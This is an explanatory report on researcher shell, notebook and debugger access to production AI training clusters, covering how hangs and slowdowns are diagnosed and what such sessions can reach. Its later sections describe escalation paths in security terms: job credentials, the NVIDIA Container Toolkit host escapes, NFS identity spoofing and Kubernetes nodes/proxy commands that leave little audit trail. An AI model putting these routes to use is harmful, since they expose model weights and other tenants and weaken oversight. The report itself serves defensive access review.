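# Researcher shell and notebook access to production training clusters

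## How people reach the machines that are training a model

Training a large AI model means running one program on hundreds or thousands of processors at once, sometimes for months. The processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in servers connected by a fast network to form a training cluster. Most of the time, nobody needs to log in to those servers. A researcher submits the program, and other software places it on the machines and restarts it when something breaks. But some failures leave nothing useful in the logs, so people log in while the program is still running to investigate. They can do this in several ways, from a command line to a notebook in a web browser, which differ considerably in what they let a person see and change.

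### From submission to a running job

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) operate two research clusters at Meta, one of 16,000 GPUs and one of 8,000, and follow a job through the whole system in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. A researcher writes a short script that specifies what to run and how many GPUs it needs, then submits it to a scheduler, the program that decides which job gets which machines and when. Meta uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler first developed for supercomputers. Slurm divides the job into tasks and places them on nodes. A node is one server, and each of Meta's has eight GPUs.

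Hundreds of people use these clusters at once, so a scheduler decides whose jobs run. Each group has a quota of GPUs, and a high-priority job can interrupt a lower-priority one that has run for at least two hours. A tenant is a team, project or customer that shares a cluster with others. Tenant isolation is the set of barriers that prevent one tenant from reaching another's jobs, data or credentials.

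A large training job needs all its GPUs at once, so Slurm doesn't start it until enough nodes are free. The job then starts its worker processes, usually one per GPU. Each process has a number called its rank, and engineers also call the process itself a rank. The ranks must connect to one another before training begins. In PyTorch, a widely used training library, the call that sets up the process group doesn't return until every rank has joined.

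On many clusters these processes run inside a container, which is a group of processes that the operating system gives its own view of the machine's files and processes. Each job can therefore use its own software libraries, and other jobs on the machine are normally not visible from inside the container. Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers across many servers, handles them in units called pods. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance trains its language models this way. Meta instead allocates physical machines directly on its two research clusters.

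The job produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. During training the weights sit in GPU memory, and the largest jobs split them across ranks because the model and its working state do not fit on one GPU. According to Wan and colleagues, Adam, a standard optimizer (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight), takes six times as much GPU memory as the weights. At each training step, each rank processes its share of the data and computes gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. The ranks then combine their gradients in a collective, a communication step in which all members of a group must take part. Meta's nodes have one network for this traffic and a second, slower one for scheduling and storage.

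A training job periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and usually of the optimizer state, from which training can resume after a crash. The larger jobs on Meta's research clusters typically save one every hour. Checkpoints are often terabytes in size and usually go to storage that many nodes share. At Meta, one of the shared file systems that accept checkpoints also holds users' home directories and Python environments. ByteDance saves a checkpoint at every training step to the memory and local disks of the training machines, with backup pieces on other machines in the job. The weights of a model in training are therefore stored in other places besides the GPUs, and a node where someone has a session may contain or connect to several of them.

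### Why one stopped rank stops the rest

A sum over a thousand ranks can't finish until every rank contributes its term. If one rank never enters the collective, the other 999 wait inside it, even though they work properly. The job stops making progress without crashing, which is known as a hang.

Wan and colleagues describe a case with 16 machines in which machine 15 stalls in a collective operation. Machines 12 to 15 form a chain, each holding a different slice of the model's layers and passing results to the next, so machine 14 blocks while trying to send and machines 12 and 13 block while trying to receive. Machines 0 to 11 have no fault, but after finishing their own computation they get stuck waiting to combine gradients with the other machines.

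A hung job waits until a configurable timer runs out. Kokolis and colleagues describe waits of several minutes, and Wan and colleagues describe waits of 30 or 60 minutes, during which the job writes no logs. On 9,600 GPUs, the size of one of ByteDance's production jobs, a 30-minute timer uses 4,800 GPU-hours before anyone gets an error message. The message may also point to the wrong place, because the rank that reports the timeout is often healthy, and the fault lies with another rank that never started the operation because, say, it was stuck loading the next batch of data. The processes hold the record of what they were doing mainly in their own memory, which a restart wipes. This is the main technical reason people want to get onto the machines before anyone kills the job.

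### The ways in

The oldest route is SSH, a protocol that opens an encrypted connection to another computer and gives the user a shell there. A shell is an interactive command line that runs each command with the user's permissions and prints the result. Clusters usually separate login nodes, where people prepare and submit jobs, from compute nodes, where the jobs run. Connecting to a login node over SSH is routine. A user who connects to a compute node while a job is running can list the job's processes, read any files the account can read, check GPU usage and start new programs.

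How freely people can log in to compute nodes depends on configuration, and the defaults can be loose. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, ships a version of Slurm whose compute nodes accept SSH by default. Until the customer adds a restriction, any user with a registered key can log in to any compute node and run work that Slurm does not track. The restriction is a small module described in *pam_slurm_adopt*, by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. The module refuses SSH to anyone without a running job on that node. When it admits someone, it attaches the session to that person's job, so the job's resource limits apply and the session's processes end when the job does.

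A user can also open a shell through Slurm by giving the `srun` command the number of a running job. The shell starts inside that job's allocation, and NHR@KIT, a German academic computing centre, documents how to choose a particular node. The shell shares processors with the running training tasks, and Slurm cancels it when the original job ends. On a node that hosts several jobs, this route is better than SSH, which may put the user in the wrong job. FAU's *How can I attach to a running Slurm job*, from the computing centre of the university in Erlangen, warns that only the Slurm route shows the right GPU in this situation. SchedMD's *sattach* describes a narrower Slurm command that connects the user only to the input and output streams of a running job step, which is enough to watch what the tasks print or attach a parallel debugger.

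On a Kubernetes cluster the equivalent is `kubectl exec`, which opens a shell inside a running container. It needs no SSH server in the container and no account on the node, because Kubernetes controls access. *Get a Shell to a Running Container*, in the Kubernetes documentation, shows a user listing processes, installing software, capturing network traffic and writing a file that the container's web server then serves. In a container running a training job, the same kind of session could change a file that the job is about to read.

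Cloud providers also offer shell access, controlled through their own permission systems. Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell* describes a browser terminal with a separate link for each training node. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets users of its SageMaker training service open a shell in a running training container through Systems Manager, a general management tool. Each host in a distributed job is a separate target, and the customer can choose to log the commands and their output. Permission is tied to the user's cloud account, so an administrator can grant or withdraw it without touching the machine. AWS doesn't allow these sessions in containers with network isolation, because they need an outbound connection from the container.

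A notebook server such as JupyterLab presents a web page on which the user writes code in small cells, runs them one by one and sees the results underneath. People use notebooks to plot a loss curve or inspect a batch of data. When the server runs on a training node, the code in the cells runs there too, so a notebook gives nearly the same access as a shell. According to Microsoft's *Debug jobs and monitor training progress*, the owner of an Azure job can run JupyterLab, the code editor VS Code or SSH in the job's container, and can open a terminal from within JupyterLab. Only the owner can connect. Anyone judging access rules should therefore treat a notebook on a training node as a shell.

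The last route is to attach a debugger to the running training process, pause it and read its variables. Most training code is written in Python, and version 3.14 made this much easier. A 2024 design proposal by Python's developers set out an interface through which a debugger can attach to a live process by its process number. Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* explains that the debugger leaves the process a request to run a script, which the interpreter runs when it next reaches a safe point. The script runs inside the rank, with the rank's own data and permissions. A rank waiting in a collective may not reach a safe point for a long while, so this method can fail during a hang, when people want it most. Tools that read the process's memory from outside do not have to wait for a safe point.

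### Containers, hosts and root

What a session can do depends mostly on whether it runs inside or outside a container and whether it runs as root.

From a shell inside a container, a user can see the container's files and processes, plus any storage and credentials the job has brought in. From a shell on the host, the underlying server, a user may be able to see every container on that server, including those of other tenants. The names do not always make clear which kind of shell a user is getting. CoreWeave's *Compute and login nodes* describes a Slurm "node" as a Kubernetes pod that maps to a physical machine. A researcher who connects to a compute node there by SSH lands in a container, whereas the same command on a cluster that runs directly on the hardware opens a shell on the host.

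Root is the account with full administrative power. An ordinary user can inspect and stop only their own processes, which often include the ranks of their own job. Root on the host can inspect and stop anyone's, and safeguards tend to exempt it. SchedMD's SSH module, for example, always admits root, before it checks the Slurm configuration. Root inside a container is more limited. It can usually install packages and rewrite any file in the container, as in the Kubernetes example, but the operating system withholds some powers unless the operator adds them. Debugging can require these added powers. Python's instructions for attaching to a process in a container call for either an extra capability (a single named slice of root's power) or "privileged" mode, which removes much of the separation between container and host. An engineer who is pressed for time may well choose privileged mode.

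### Production and development

A production run here means a training run whose weights somebody intends to keep or deploy, and a cluster is a production cluster while it carries such runs. Development is everything else, such as trying out an idea, fixing a script, or testing a data loader on one GPU. The two kinds of work often share machines, which makes it harder to allow free access for one and keep tight control over the other.

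People often do not reach the machines that are training a model. On Meta's research clusters, more than 40% of jobs use a single GPU, for development or model evaluation, and they share the cluster with runs on thousands of GPUs. Meta pretrained Llama 2, whose weights it released publicly, on both its research cluster and its production clusters, according to the model card in *Llama 2* (2023). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta moved training to production clusters for Llama 3, and gives reliability at scale as the reason.

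Separate hardware would not remove the problem, because engineers keep developing a production run while it is under way. Wan and colleagues liken large-scale training to a scientific experiment. Over three months, ByteDance's engineers manually stopped jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, which made up 17.3% of all incidents on the platform. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because people kept adjusting it.

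Production runs can also draw on researchers' personal storage. The text corpus for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss open model, was spread over researchers' personal scratch directories, with no single list of its contents. The launch scripts found only part of it, so the first run of the smaller model accidentally trained without the English quality-web, mathematics and code subsets. The team discarded the run, both for this reason and because the learning rate was badly chosen. Since files in personal directories fed straight into a production model, anyone able to write to those directories could have affected the result.

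The people who run such clusters have to balance access against security, because a session that lets a researcher find out why a rank has stopped often also lets them read the weights or alter the job. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is an early public statement of both needs by a leading laboratory. It ranks unreleased weights as the most important thing to protect, but also says that "researchers must have sufficient access to resources and the underlying compute infrastructure". The company's response included an approval system for sensitive resources. It also held that exceptions to its security rules are sometimes vital to research, and that other controls must make up for them.

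## Finding out why a run has hung, slowed down or gone wrong

Most failed training runs leave an error message that points to the faulty machine or line of code. People log in to the nodes mainly when there is no such message. Wan and colleagues counted incidents of every sort at ByteDance over three months and 778,135 language-model training jobs:

| Incident | Count | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
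| Explicit failure (GPU error, full disk, out of memory and so on) | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| Hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Slowdown | 442 | 0.8% |
| Invalid (NaN) value | 148 | 0.3% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

The percentages are shares of about 55,000 incidents, not of jobs. The platform had roughly one hang for every 141 jobs. NaN ("not a number") is the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation.

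ByteDance's systems detect an explicit failure in about a minute, and locating it takes another 2 to 15 minutes. The hang on machine 15 described earlier took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another case, finding a GPU that was returning wrong results took more than eight hours of stress tests.

Other companies report the same imbalance. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers three months on a 1,000-GPU cluster. Hangs and slowdowns made up 35.2% of the 91 interruptions but took 70 hours to diagnose, or 58.8% of all diagnosis time. They averaged a little over two hours each, against about 50 minutes for other interruptions. At Meta, a timeout in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives, typically takes hours to days to debug and sometimes weeks (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026, *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*). The longest average, 34.7 hours,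 comes from *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 428 failure reports at a large cloud provider. Users there usually file a report only after trying to fix the problem themselves, so the sample leans towards hard cases.

Good automation leaves few of these cases for people. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's 2024 training run, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. Those three don't include the times when somebody only looked at a running job.

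Smaller teams have had to do more by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes engineers submitting a new job after every error. This required access to the scheduler but not to the nodes.

### One hang, step by step

Suppose a job on 40 nodes, each with eight GPUs, stops printing its loss. An engineer has a shell on the cluster and permission to run commands inside the job.

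The engineer first checks whether any rank has died. `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's status command, lists each GPU's load, temperature and processes, so a missing GPU or process is easy to spot. The load figure can be misleading because a GPU waiting in a collective often runs an endless loop and so looks busy. The engineer also checks the kernel log, the operating system's record of hardware and driver events, for an Xid, the NVIDIA driver's code for a GPU error. An Xid on one node can immediately show where the fault is.

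If the hardware looks healthy, the engineer needs to know what each process was doing when it stopped. A stack trace lists the function a process is in, the function that called it, and so on back to the start of the program. The usual tool for Python is py-spy, an open-source profiler that takes a process number and prints the stack of each thread. It reads the process's memory from outside, so the training code needs no preparation. It pauses the process while it reads, unless the user turns this off, but this does little harm to a job that has already stopped. One option also prints local variables, which can include whatever data the function was handling.

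Engineers often lack the permissions they need to inspect a hung process. By default, Linux requires root to attach py-spy to a process that py-spy did not start. In a Kubernetes container, py-spy needs `SYS_PTRACE`, the capability to inspect other processes, which Kubernetes withholds by default. Adding it to the settings of a running workload can make Kubernetes replace the containers, which ends the hang the engineer wants to study. A temporary debugging container attached to the pod avoids this, if the cluster's policy allows one with that capability. *Profiling with py-spy*, in the documentation for the distributed Python framework Ray, warns that two of Kubernetes' standard security policies, "baseline" and "restricted", forbid adding `SYS_PTRACE`. CoreWeave's *Profile Python applications on SUNK* also calls for looser kernel settings on the nodes. Operators therefore need to decide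 before a job starts whether anyone will be able to inspect its processes.

Inspecting 320 processes one at a time would take too long. *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) gives a single `srun` command that runs py-spy on all 40 nodes of a Slurm job and writes one file per node. The command has to request zero GPUs, or Slurm won't start it until the training job ends. On clusters without Slurm, a similar tool does the same over SSH.

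The engineer then compares the stacks and looks for one that differs from the rest. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the easy case, in which one rank has stopped in an ordinary function while all the others wait in a collective, so the fault lies with that rank's machine. The comparison has to include helper processes, because a rank may be waiting for a separate process that loads data or writes checkpoints. Identical stacks can also mislead when a collective sits inside a loop, because one rank may be in the first pass and another in the second while both stacks show the same line number.

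Numbering the collectives solves that problem. Liu and colleagues give an example in which most ranks are waiting in collective 812, a few are still at 811, and one has stopped launching collectives. The engineer works backwards to the earliest point where the ranks diverge, then reads the code there. One rank had left the training step early, probably because a stopping rule or an error handler ran on that rank alone. The numbers come from a flight recorder, if someone enabled it before the run.

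When the Python stack ends at a call into a C or C++ library, py-spy can often show the native stack as well. If that isn't enough, the engineer can attach gdb, the standard Linux debugger, or save a core file (a copy of the process's memory) to examine later. Neither method works on every process. Bekman and Foreman found that py-spy couldn't attach to processes that had stopped responding after a serious hardware fault. They instead reran the job and logged every Python call, which slows training and can produce many gigabytes of text.

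If all ranks have stopped in the same collective, the information needed to find the cause is inside the GPUs. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* describes the tool for reading it, cuda-gdb, an extension of gdb that debugs GPU and CPU code together. In one common form of collective, the ranks pass pieces of data around a ring in steps, and each GPU counts its steps. Cui and colleagues attach cuda-gdb to all the ranks at once and read the counts. The connection with the lowest count leads to the faulty GPU. When they tested this on 16 GPUs by deliberately suspending one, the method took between 29 seconds and just over five minutes. The usual alternative is to kill the job and run communication tests across every group of ranks, which in their experience can take over half an hour on a thousand GPUs.

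An engineer can also save the GPU's state to a file. *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows how to trigger such a dump on a hung program and use cuda-gdb to find the exact line where it is stuck. The engineer has to enable the feature before the program starts, and killing the process before taking the dump loses the state. The dump can leave out the GPU's main memory, which holds the model's weights, as it does in that example, so reading the state of a live GPU doesn't have to produce a copy of the model.

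*Mycroft* (2025) describes ByteDance engineers ruling out causes in a similar order. They check Python stacks for stalled data loading or checkpointing, then the flight recorder for ranks that are out of step. If neither shows a fault, they look inside the communication library.

By now the engineer suspects either the code or a machine. Published figures differ on which is more likely. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, an analysis of timeouts at Meta, attributes more than 60% to the CPU side, for example to slow data loading or to ranks taking different paths through the code, and 20–30% to networks and hardware. Wan and colleagues found that infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs in ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, and user code caused the other five. Scale probably explains part of the difference, since a larger job has more hardware that can fail. Also, three of the four training systems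 in Meta's breakdown served recommendation models, not language models. The categories overlap too, because a rank waiting for broken storage could count as a CPU-side problem at Meta and as infrastructure at ByteDance.

So far the engineer has only read things, but testing the hypothesis usually means changing something. To test the code, the engineer adds print statements just before the call that hangs, or turns on debugging settings, and restarts the job. Testing a machine requires the job to release that machine's GPUs. ByteDance runs NVIDIA's diagnostic suite on each suspect machine, then a data exchange among the GPUs inside it, then an exchange with neighbouring machines.

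A production team may restart a run before it knows exactly what went wrong. ByteDance often removes a whole group of machines, such as eight at once, and restarts on spares, even though usually only one or two are faulty. In one hang, the engineers needed several days of background tests to find the cause, which was defective cores in two machines. Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, replacing machines based on automatic checks resolved 32.5% of failures, and retrying resolved another 22.7%. Restarting a run can therefore require much less access than finding out why it stopped.

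### A slow node

In a slow run, one slow GPU can hold back thousands of others, just as a stopped rank does in a hang. Overall throughput therefore shows that there is a problem but not where it is.

To find the slow part, the engineer needs timings of the same operation on every rank. Cui and colleagues compare how fast each GPU performs identical calculations to find any running below its normal clock speed. For a suspected network fault, they compare transfer rates with earlier measurements, then repeatedly split the machines into halves and test them until they find the faulty one. At Gu and colleagues' company, calculation or data loading accounted for 81.8% of slow cases, and communication alone for 11.1%.

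Stored measurements are often enough to diagnose a problem with a run. When NVIDIA deliberately restricted the network in one experiment, a dashboard showed throughput falling from about 310 to 268 trillion operations per second per GPU. Stored measurements also help with the many slowdowns that come from software. Cui and colleagues counted 135 slowdowns in 3,047 jobs, and 78 of them were lasting slowdowns that followed changes to code or settings. An engineer finds these by comparing the run with earlier healthy runs, and a shell on the node adds little.

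Inspecting a live node helps when the cause is something nobody measures, such as another program competing for the same CPU. *TrainMover* (2024) includes such programs in its list of interruptions, and cites a study in which background tasks and network anomalies slowed training by 34.59% on average. An engineer who listed the node's running processes would see the competing program in seconds, if it was still running.

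If the existing measurements are too coarse, engineers have to turn on more detailed ones. During the Llama 3 run, Meta did this on the live job through configuration changes that needed no restart. These changes alter a running job, but far more narrowly than a shell would allow. Diagnosis can also have side effects. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic suite once slowed GPUs down by removing a lock that engineers had placed on their clock speed.

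### A loss spike

The loss measures the model's error and normally falls slowly over a run. If it jumps, the cause may be a bad batch of data, an unsuitable setting such as the learning rate, a bug, or faulty hardware. ByteDance's monitoring treats a fivefold rise in the loss, or in the overall size of the gradients, as a sign of a fault.

A researcher investigating a spike needs the history of both measurements, the batches that came just before it, a list of recent code changes, and a checkpoint from before the trouble started. A well-run job stores all of these. By the time anyone looks, the process has usually moved on to other batches, so its memory holds little else that would help, and the researcher doesn't need to be on the node. The stored records are still sensitive, since a checkpoint contains the weights and a batch contains training data, so moving the investigation off the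 node does not by itself reduce what the researcher could copy.

Fixing the problem means changing the run. ByteDance's engineers may skip the offending batches or adjust settings, and then restart. Meta, however, saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and did not have to intervene to correct any divergence.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption happens when a processor returns a wrong result without raising an error. A single bad gradient enters the next collective, and the following update spreads the error to every rank, so inspecting the live ranks afterwards gives little evidence of where it began. Confirmed cases are rare, accounting for six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run.

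The engineer needs a calculation whose right answer is already known. When ByteDance's monitoring detects a NaN loss, the system first runs standard GPU and network tests. NVIDIA's diagnostic suite catches only about 70% of faults at ByteDance, so the system then runs a stricter test, in which each machine loads a reference model with preset weights and performs one training step on a fixed input. The system compares the results bit by bit. If every machine passes, the next steps are to restart the job and then to revert to an earlier version of the code.

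If the fault persists, ByteDance replays a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first replay uses groups of four neighbours, and the fault might appear in the group 12 to 15. The second replay groups every sixth machine, and the fault might then appear in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which matches ByteDance's experience. Dealing with a NaN value took 71 minutes on average and two hours at most. Only 1.23% of failures in the 19 large jobs reached the replay stage.

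All of these tests need the GPUs, so the production job has to stop. But the reference test uses preset weights, and the people who run it don't need to see the real ones.

### Which tasks need a live session

The failure reports that Jiang and colleagues studied give a rough idea of how often engineers can diagnose a failure from records. Training logs alone were enough for 53.9% of the failures. Another 36.0% needed logs together with other monitoring data, such as GPU use and packet loss, and logs did not help with the remaining 10.1%. Support engineers worked largely from material that users had uploaded. The study sorted failures by the data that engineers used, not by whether anyone opened a shell, so the 10.1% is not an estimate of how often a shell is necessary.

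At ByteDance, people most often step in to restart a run with changed code or data, which doesn't require a shell on a node. On two large production jobs, engineers made all such changes through a service that updates the code inside the existing containers, and a restart took about a minute.

The table below sorts tasks by the minimum access each one needs. "Records only" means working from stored data, which is possible even after the job has ended. A live read means inspecting a process or node while it is still in the failed state. A live change alters the job or its machines, including stopping the job to run a test. Hangs appear under live reads because a restart wipes the evidence, but many need only records if software saves the stacks and GPU state before the restart.

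| Access needed | Task | Information needed | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | Explain an explicit failure | Logs, exit codes, hardware events | None |
| Records only | Find a slowdown caused by new code | Timings from this run and earlier healthy runs | None |
| Records only | Find a slow GPU or network link | Timings and transfer rates for every rank | None, unless the link needs a test |
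| Records only | Investigate a loss spike | Loss and gradient history, data batches, code changes, an earlier checkpoint | None until someone applies a remedy |
| Live read | Find the rank that caused a hang | Python and native stacks from every rank and its helper processes | Brief pause of a job that has already stopped |
| Live read | Find a fault inside a stuck collective | GPU step counts or a GPU state dump | Brief pause of a job that has already stopped |
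| Live read | Find a program competing for a node's CPU | List of running processes and their CPU use | None |
| Live change | Collect more detailed traces | Timings that the normal settings leave out | New settings in the running job, possibly some slowdown |
| Live change | Test a suspect node | Results of GPU and communication tests | The job stops or moves to other machines |
| Live change | Locate silent data corruption | Results of calculations with known answers, or of replays | The job stops |
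| Live change | Adjust code, data or training settings | The new version and a checkpoint to resume from | The job restarts with different behaviour |

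## Working out what a shell on a training node can reach

A shell opened to find one stuck rank also gives the engineer access to any file the user's account can open, any credentials the job carries, and any machine that accepts connections from the node. A reviewer can work out what the session could reach by starting at the training process and moving outwards, checking at each step what should stop the session and whether the cluster's configuration has weakened that barrier.

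| Ring | Main barrier | What weakens it in training clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | File permissions and kernel limits on debuggers | Shells that run as the same user as the job |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and devices | Privileged mode, host networking, host directories mounted inside |
| Job's credentials | Limits on what the job's account may do | Default accounts with broad storage roles |
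| Host | The division between ordinary users and root | Flaws in the software that starts containers |
| Shared storage and fast network | File ownership and network partitions | Shared home directories, storage that trusts every node |
| Other tenants | Separate nodes, accounts and permissions | Mixed nodes, cluster-wide monitoring permissions |

A session can skip rings. A credential inside the container may give it access to a storage bucket outside the cluster without going through the host, so strong container isolation does not make up for a broad credential.

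### The process and its container

A shell inside a job usually runs as the same user as the training process, so it can read the training code, the configuration and any checkpoint on the local disk without a debugger. Many jobs also receive access tokens through environment variables. On Linux, a process can normally read the variables that another process of the same user started with, even where kernel settings stop it from attaching a debugger. Blocking debuggers therefore protects the training process's memory but leaves those tokens readable.

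A container hides the host's devices, but a training job needs some of them. The fast network between nodes typically uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes a program's memory without going through the operating system. A container that uses RDMA needs the card's device files and permission to lock memory in place. An operator can grant only those, but privileged mode also works and takes one line of configuration. That mode exposes all the host's devices, and root in a privileged container can usually mount the host's disk, so an access assessment should count a root shell in a privileged container as a root shell on the host.

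Some operators also let training containers use the host's network directly, for speed or to simplify setup. The container can then reach services that listen only on the host, and network rules written for pods often don't apply to it.

Host directories mounted inside the container are another common weakness. The most dangerous to expose is the one containing the container runtime's socket, the local connection that the node's software uses to start and control containers. Anyone who can use the socket can launch new containers or interact with running ones. The Kubernetes guide to ways around its central controls recommends restricting or forbidding mounts that include the socket, even through a parent directory. All these settings appear in the pod's specification, so a reviewer can check them without logging in to anything.

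### The job's credentials

A job needs its own identity, usually called a service account, to read training data and write checkpoints. On a cloud machine, a program normally gets the credentials for that identity from the metadata service, a local address that returns a short-lived access token. A person typing in the job's container gets the same token as the training program, so they have the job's permissions as well as their own. With host networking, a container may also be able to get the host's credentials, which sometimes have broader permissions.

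Google's managed training service, long known as Vertex AI and now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is a good example because Google documents each step. Browser terminals are available only if the job's creator turns on `enableWebAccess`. Opening one requires permission to create, view and cancel jobs in the project, which the ordinary "Agent Platform User" role includes. A colleague with that role can therefore open a shell in someone else's job, whereas on Azure only the job's owner can.

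The shell uses the job's service account. Google Cloud suggests using the shell to check the container's permissions. `gcloud auth list` shows the account, so it is the first command to run when working out what a session on this service can reach.

If nobody chooses an account, the job runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, which Google creates and manages. This default account can access Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, so Google Cloud recommends a custom account for jobs that should have fewer permissions. When a team attaches its own account, anyone who wants a shell in the job must also have permission to act as that account (`iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`), a requirement that doesn't apply to the default account. A custom account with few permissions therefore limits what the shell can reach and adds a check on who can open it.

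Many companies also put a network perimeter around their Google projects with a feature called VPC Service Controls. Inside the perimeter, a shell can't reach the public internet or Google Cloud resources outside it. But the administrator has to restrict both the training service and the notebook service. Google Cloud warns that if they restrict only the training service, users can open shells from machines outside the perimeter. Training jobs would probably run normally despite this mistake, so the best check is to try opening a shell from an outside machine.

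The shell closes as soon as the job ends, and any files the user created in the container disappear. To give people time to investigate a failure, Google suggests adding code that catches the error and keeps the job running for an hour. Google notes that the customer pays for that hour. The job's credentials also stay active during it. If a team copies this code into its standard template, anyone with the right role can open a shell under the job's identity for an hour after every failure. A team can reduce the risk by adding the code only when someone is ready to investigate, and by running the job under an account with limited permissions.

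*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) shows how far the default account can reach in a related Google product that runs clusters for the Python framework Ray. Someone with the read-only "Viewer" role could click a link in Google's console and get a root shell on the cluster's head node. From that shell, the researchers obtained a token for the Custom Code Service Agent, the account that ordinary training jobs also use by default. The token couldn't change anyone's permissions, but it could read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. Customers can protect themselves by removing the `aiplatform.persistentResources` permissions from people who don't need to use the machines.

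In 2024 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to gain extra permissions through custom training jobs. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the job's service agent could list every service account, manage storage buckets and access BigQuery tables. According to SC Media, Google fixed that flaw and a second one that could have leaked models. But Google treated the 2026 finding as intended behaviour, so customers should not wait for Google to narrow the default account's permissions.

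### From the container to the host

Isolation between container and host matters most on nodes that run several people's jobs. In May 2025, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz broke this isolation at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin by attacking the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit connects containers to GPUs and is part of many managed AI services.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-23266. When a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. The helper accepted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could use them to run its own code as root. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin about it on 15 July 2025. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who can't upgrade can turn the helper off.

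According to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to exploit this flaw. On a training cluster, everyone who can submit a job meets that condition. Because the flaw took effect when a container started, the attacker had to get the cluster to start an image they had prepared, and a shell in a running container was not enough. A cluster that banned shells but let researchers submit any image would still have been exposed.

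Many clusters install the toolkit through another NVIDIA package, the GPU Operator. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the Operator as affected, but AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists it alongside the repaired toolkit. Administrators can avoid relying on either list by checking the toolkit's own version on each node.

The toolkit had a similar flaw the year before, CVE-2024-0132, which also let a container take over its host. Wiz recommends never relying on containers as the only barrier between tenants, and adding a stronger one such as a virtual machine, which runs its own operating system. This advice seems sound for any node that hosts people with different clearances, since two such flaws in about a year suggest that operators should plan for another.

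### Shared storage and the fast network

On many clusters, every node mounts the same file systems. At Meta, one of them holds both checkpoints and home directories. The main barrier there is file ownership, which is recorded as a user number and a group number. But NFS, a common file-sharing protocol, is often set up so that the server accepts the user number a node reports without verifying it. Someone with root access on such a node can use another person's number to open that person's files, even if the server refuses requests from root itself. Operators can prevent this by making users prove their identity to the storage server, or by giving each node access to only the directories its jobs need.

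Shared home directories also bring credentials onto the node, because researchers often keep SSH keys and cloud tokens in them. Anyone with root on the node may be able to use those credentials, so one person's debugging session can expose accounts on systems unrelated to the job.

The fast network needs its own assessment because the host's firewall neither filters nor logs RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system. InfiniBand, a type of network common in training clusters, can divide nodes into partitions that can't communicate with one another. If the operator puts all nodes in one partition, any node can address any other. To access another machine's memory, a node still needs the program there to register the memory and share a key. But PyTorch's distributed communication doesn't encrypt its messages or check who sent them, so a job's safety depends on keeping other people's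 sessions off the networks its ranks use.

### Other tenants on Kubernetes

Someone with a host shell can also reach other nodes through monitoring software. Each Kubernetes node runs an agent called the kubelet, which starts containers and answers requests about them. Many monitoring tools collect measurements from the kubelet using a broad permission called `nodes/proxy`. Administrators usually grant only the `get` form, which looks read-only.

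In January 2026 Graham Helton, a security researcher, showed that this permission also lets its holder run commands in any pod on any node whose kubelet they can reach. This works because the kubelet checks permissions when a connection opens, and one kind of connection opens with a read request even if it then carries commands. Helton found the permission in 69 Helm charts, the packages that administrators use to install software on Kubernetes, including charts for Datadog, Grafana and Elastic. Some of the charts use the permission only when certain options are turned on.

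An ordinary training container should not have this permission. But a user with root on the host can read the credentials of every container there, including a monitoring agent's. They could use those credentials to run commands on other nodes, so a shell on one host could reach the whole cluster.

These commands also leave little trace in the audit log. When someone opens a shell with `kubectl exec`, the request passes through the API server, the cluster's central entry point, which can log the full command. When a request went straight to the kubelet, Helton found that the log recorded only the permission check, not the command.

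Helton reported the problem on 1 November 2025. On 23 January 2026 the Kubernetes security team replied that the behaviour was intended and that the team would not issue a CVE number. The team agreed that the permission was risky but considered a second permission check "brittle" and preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions. Helton objected that Kubernetes 1.35 had already added such a check for `pods/exec`, the permission behind `kubectl exec`.

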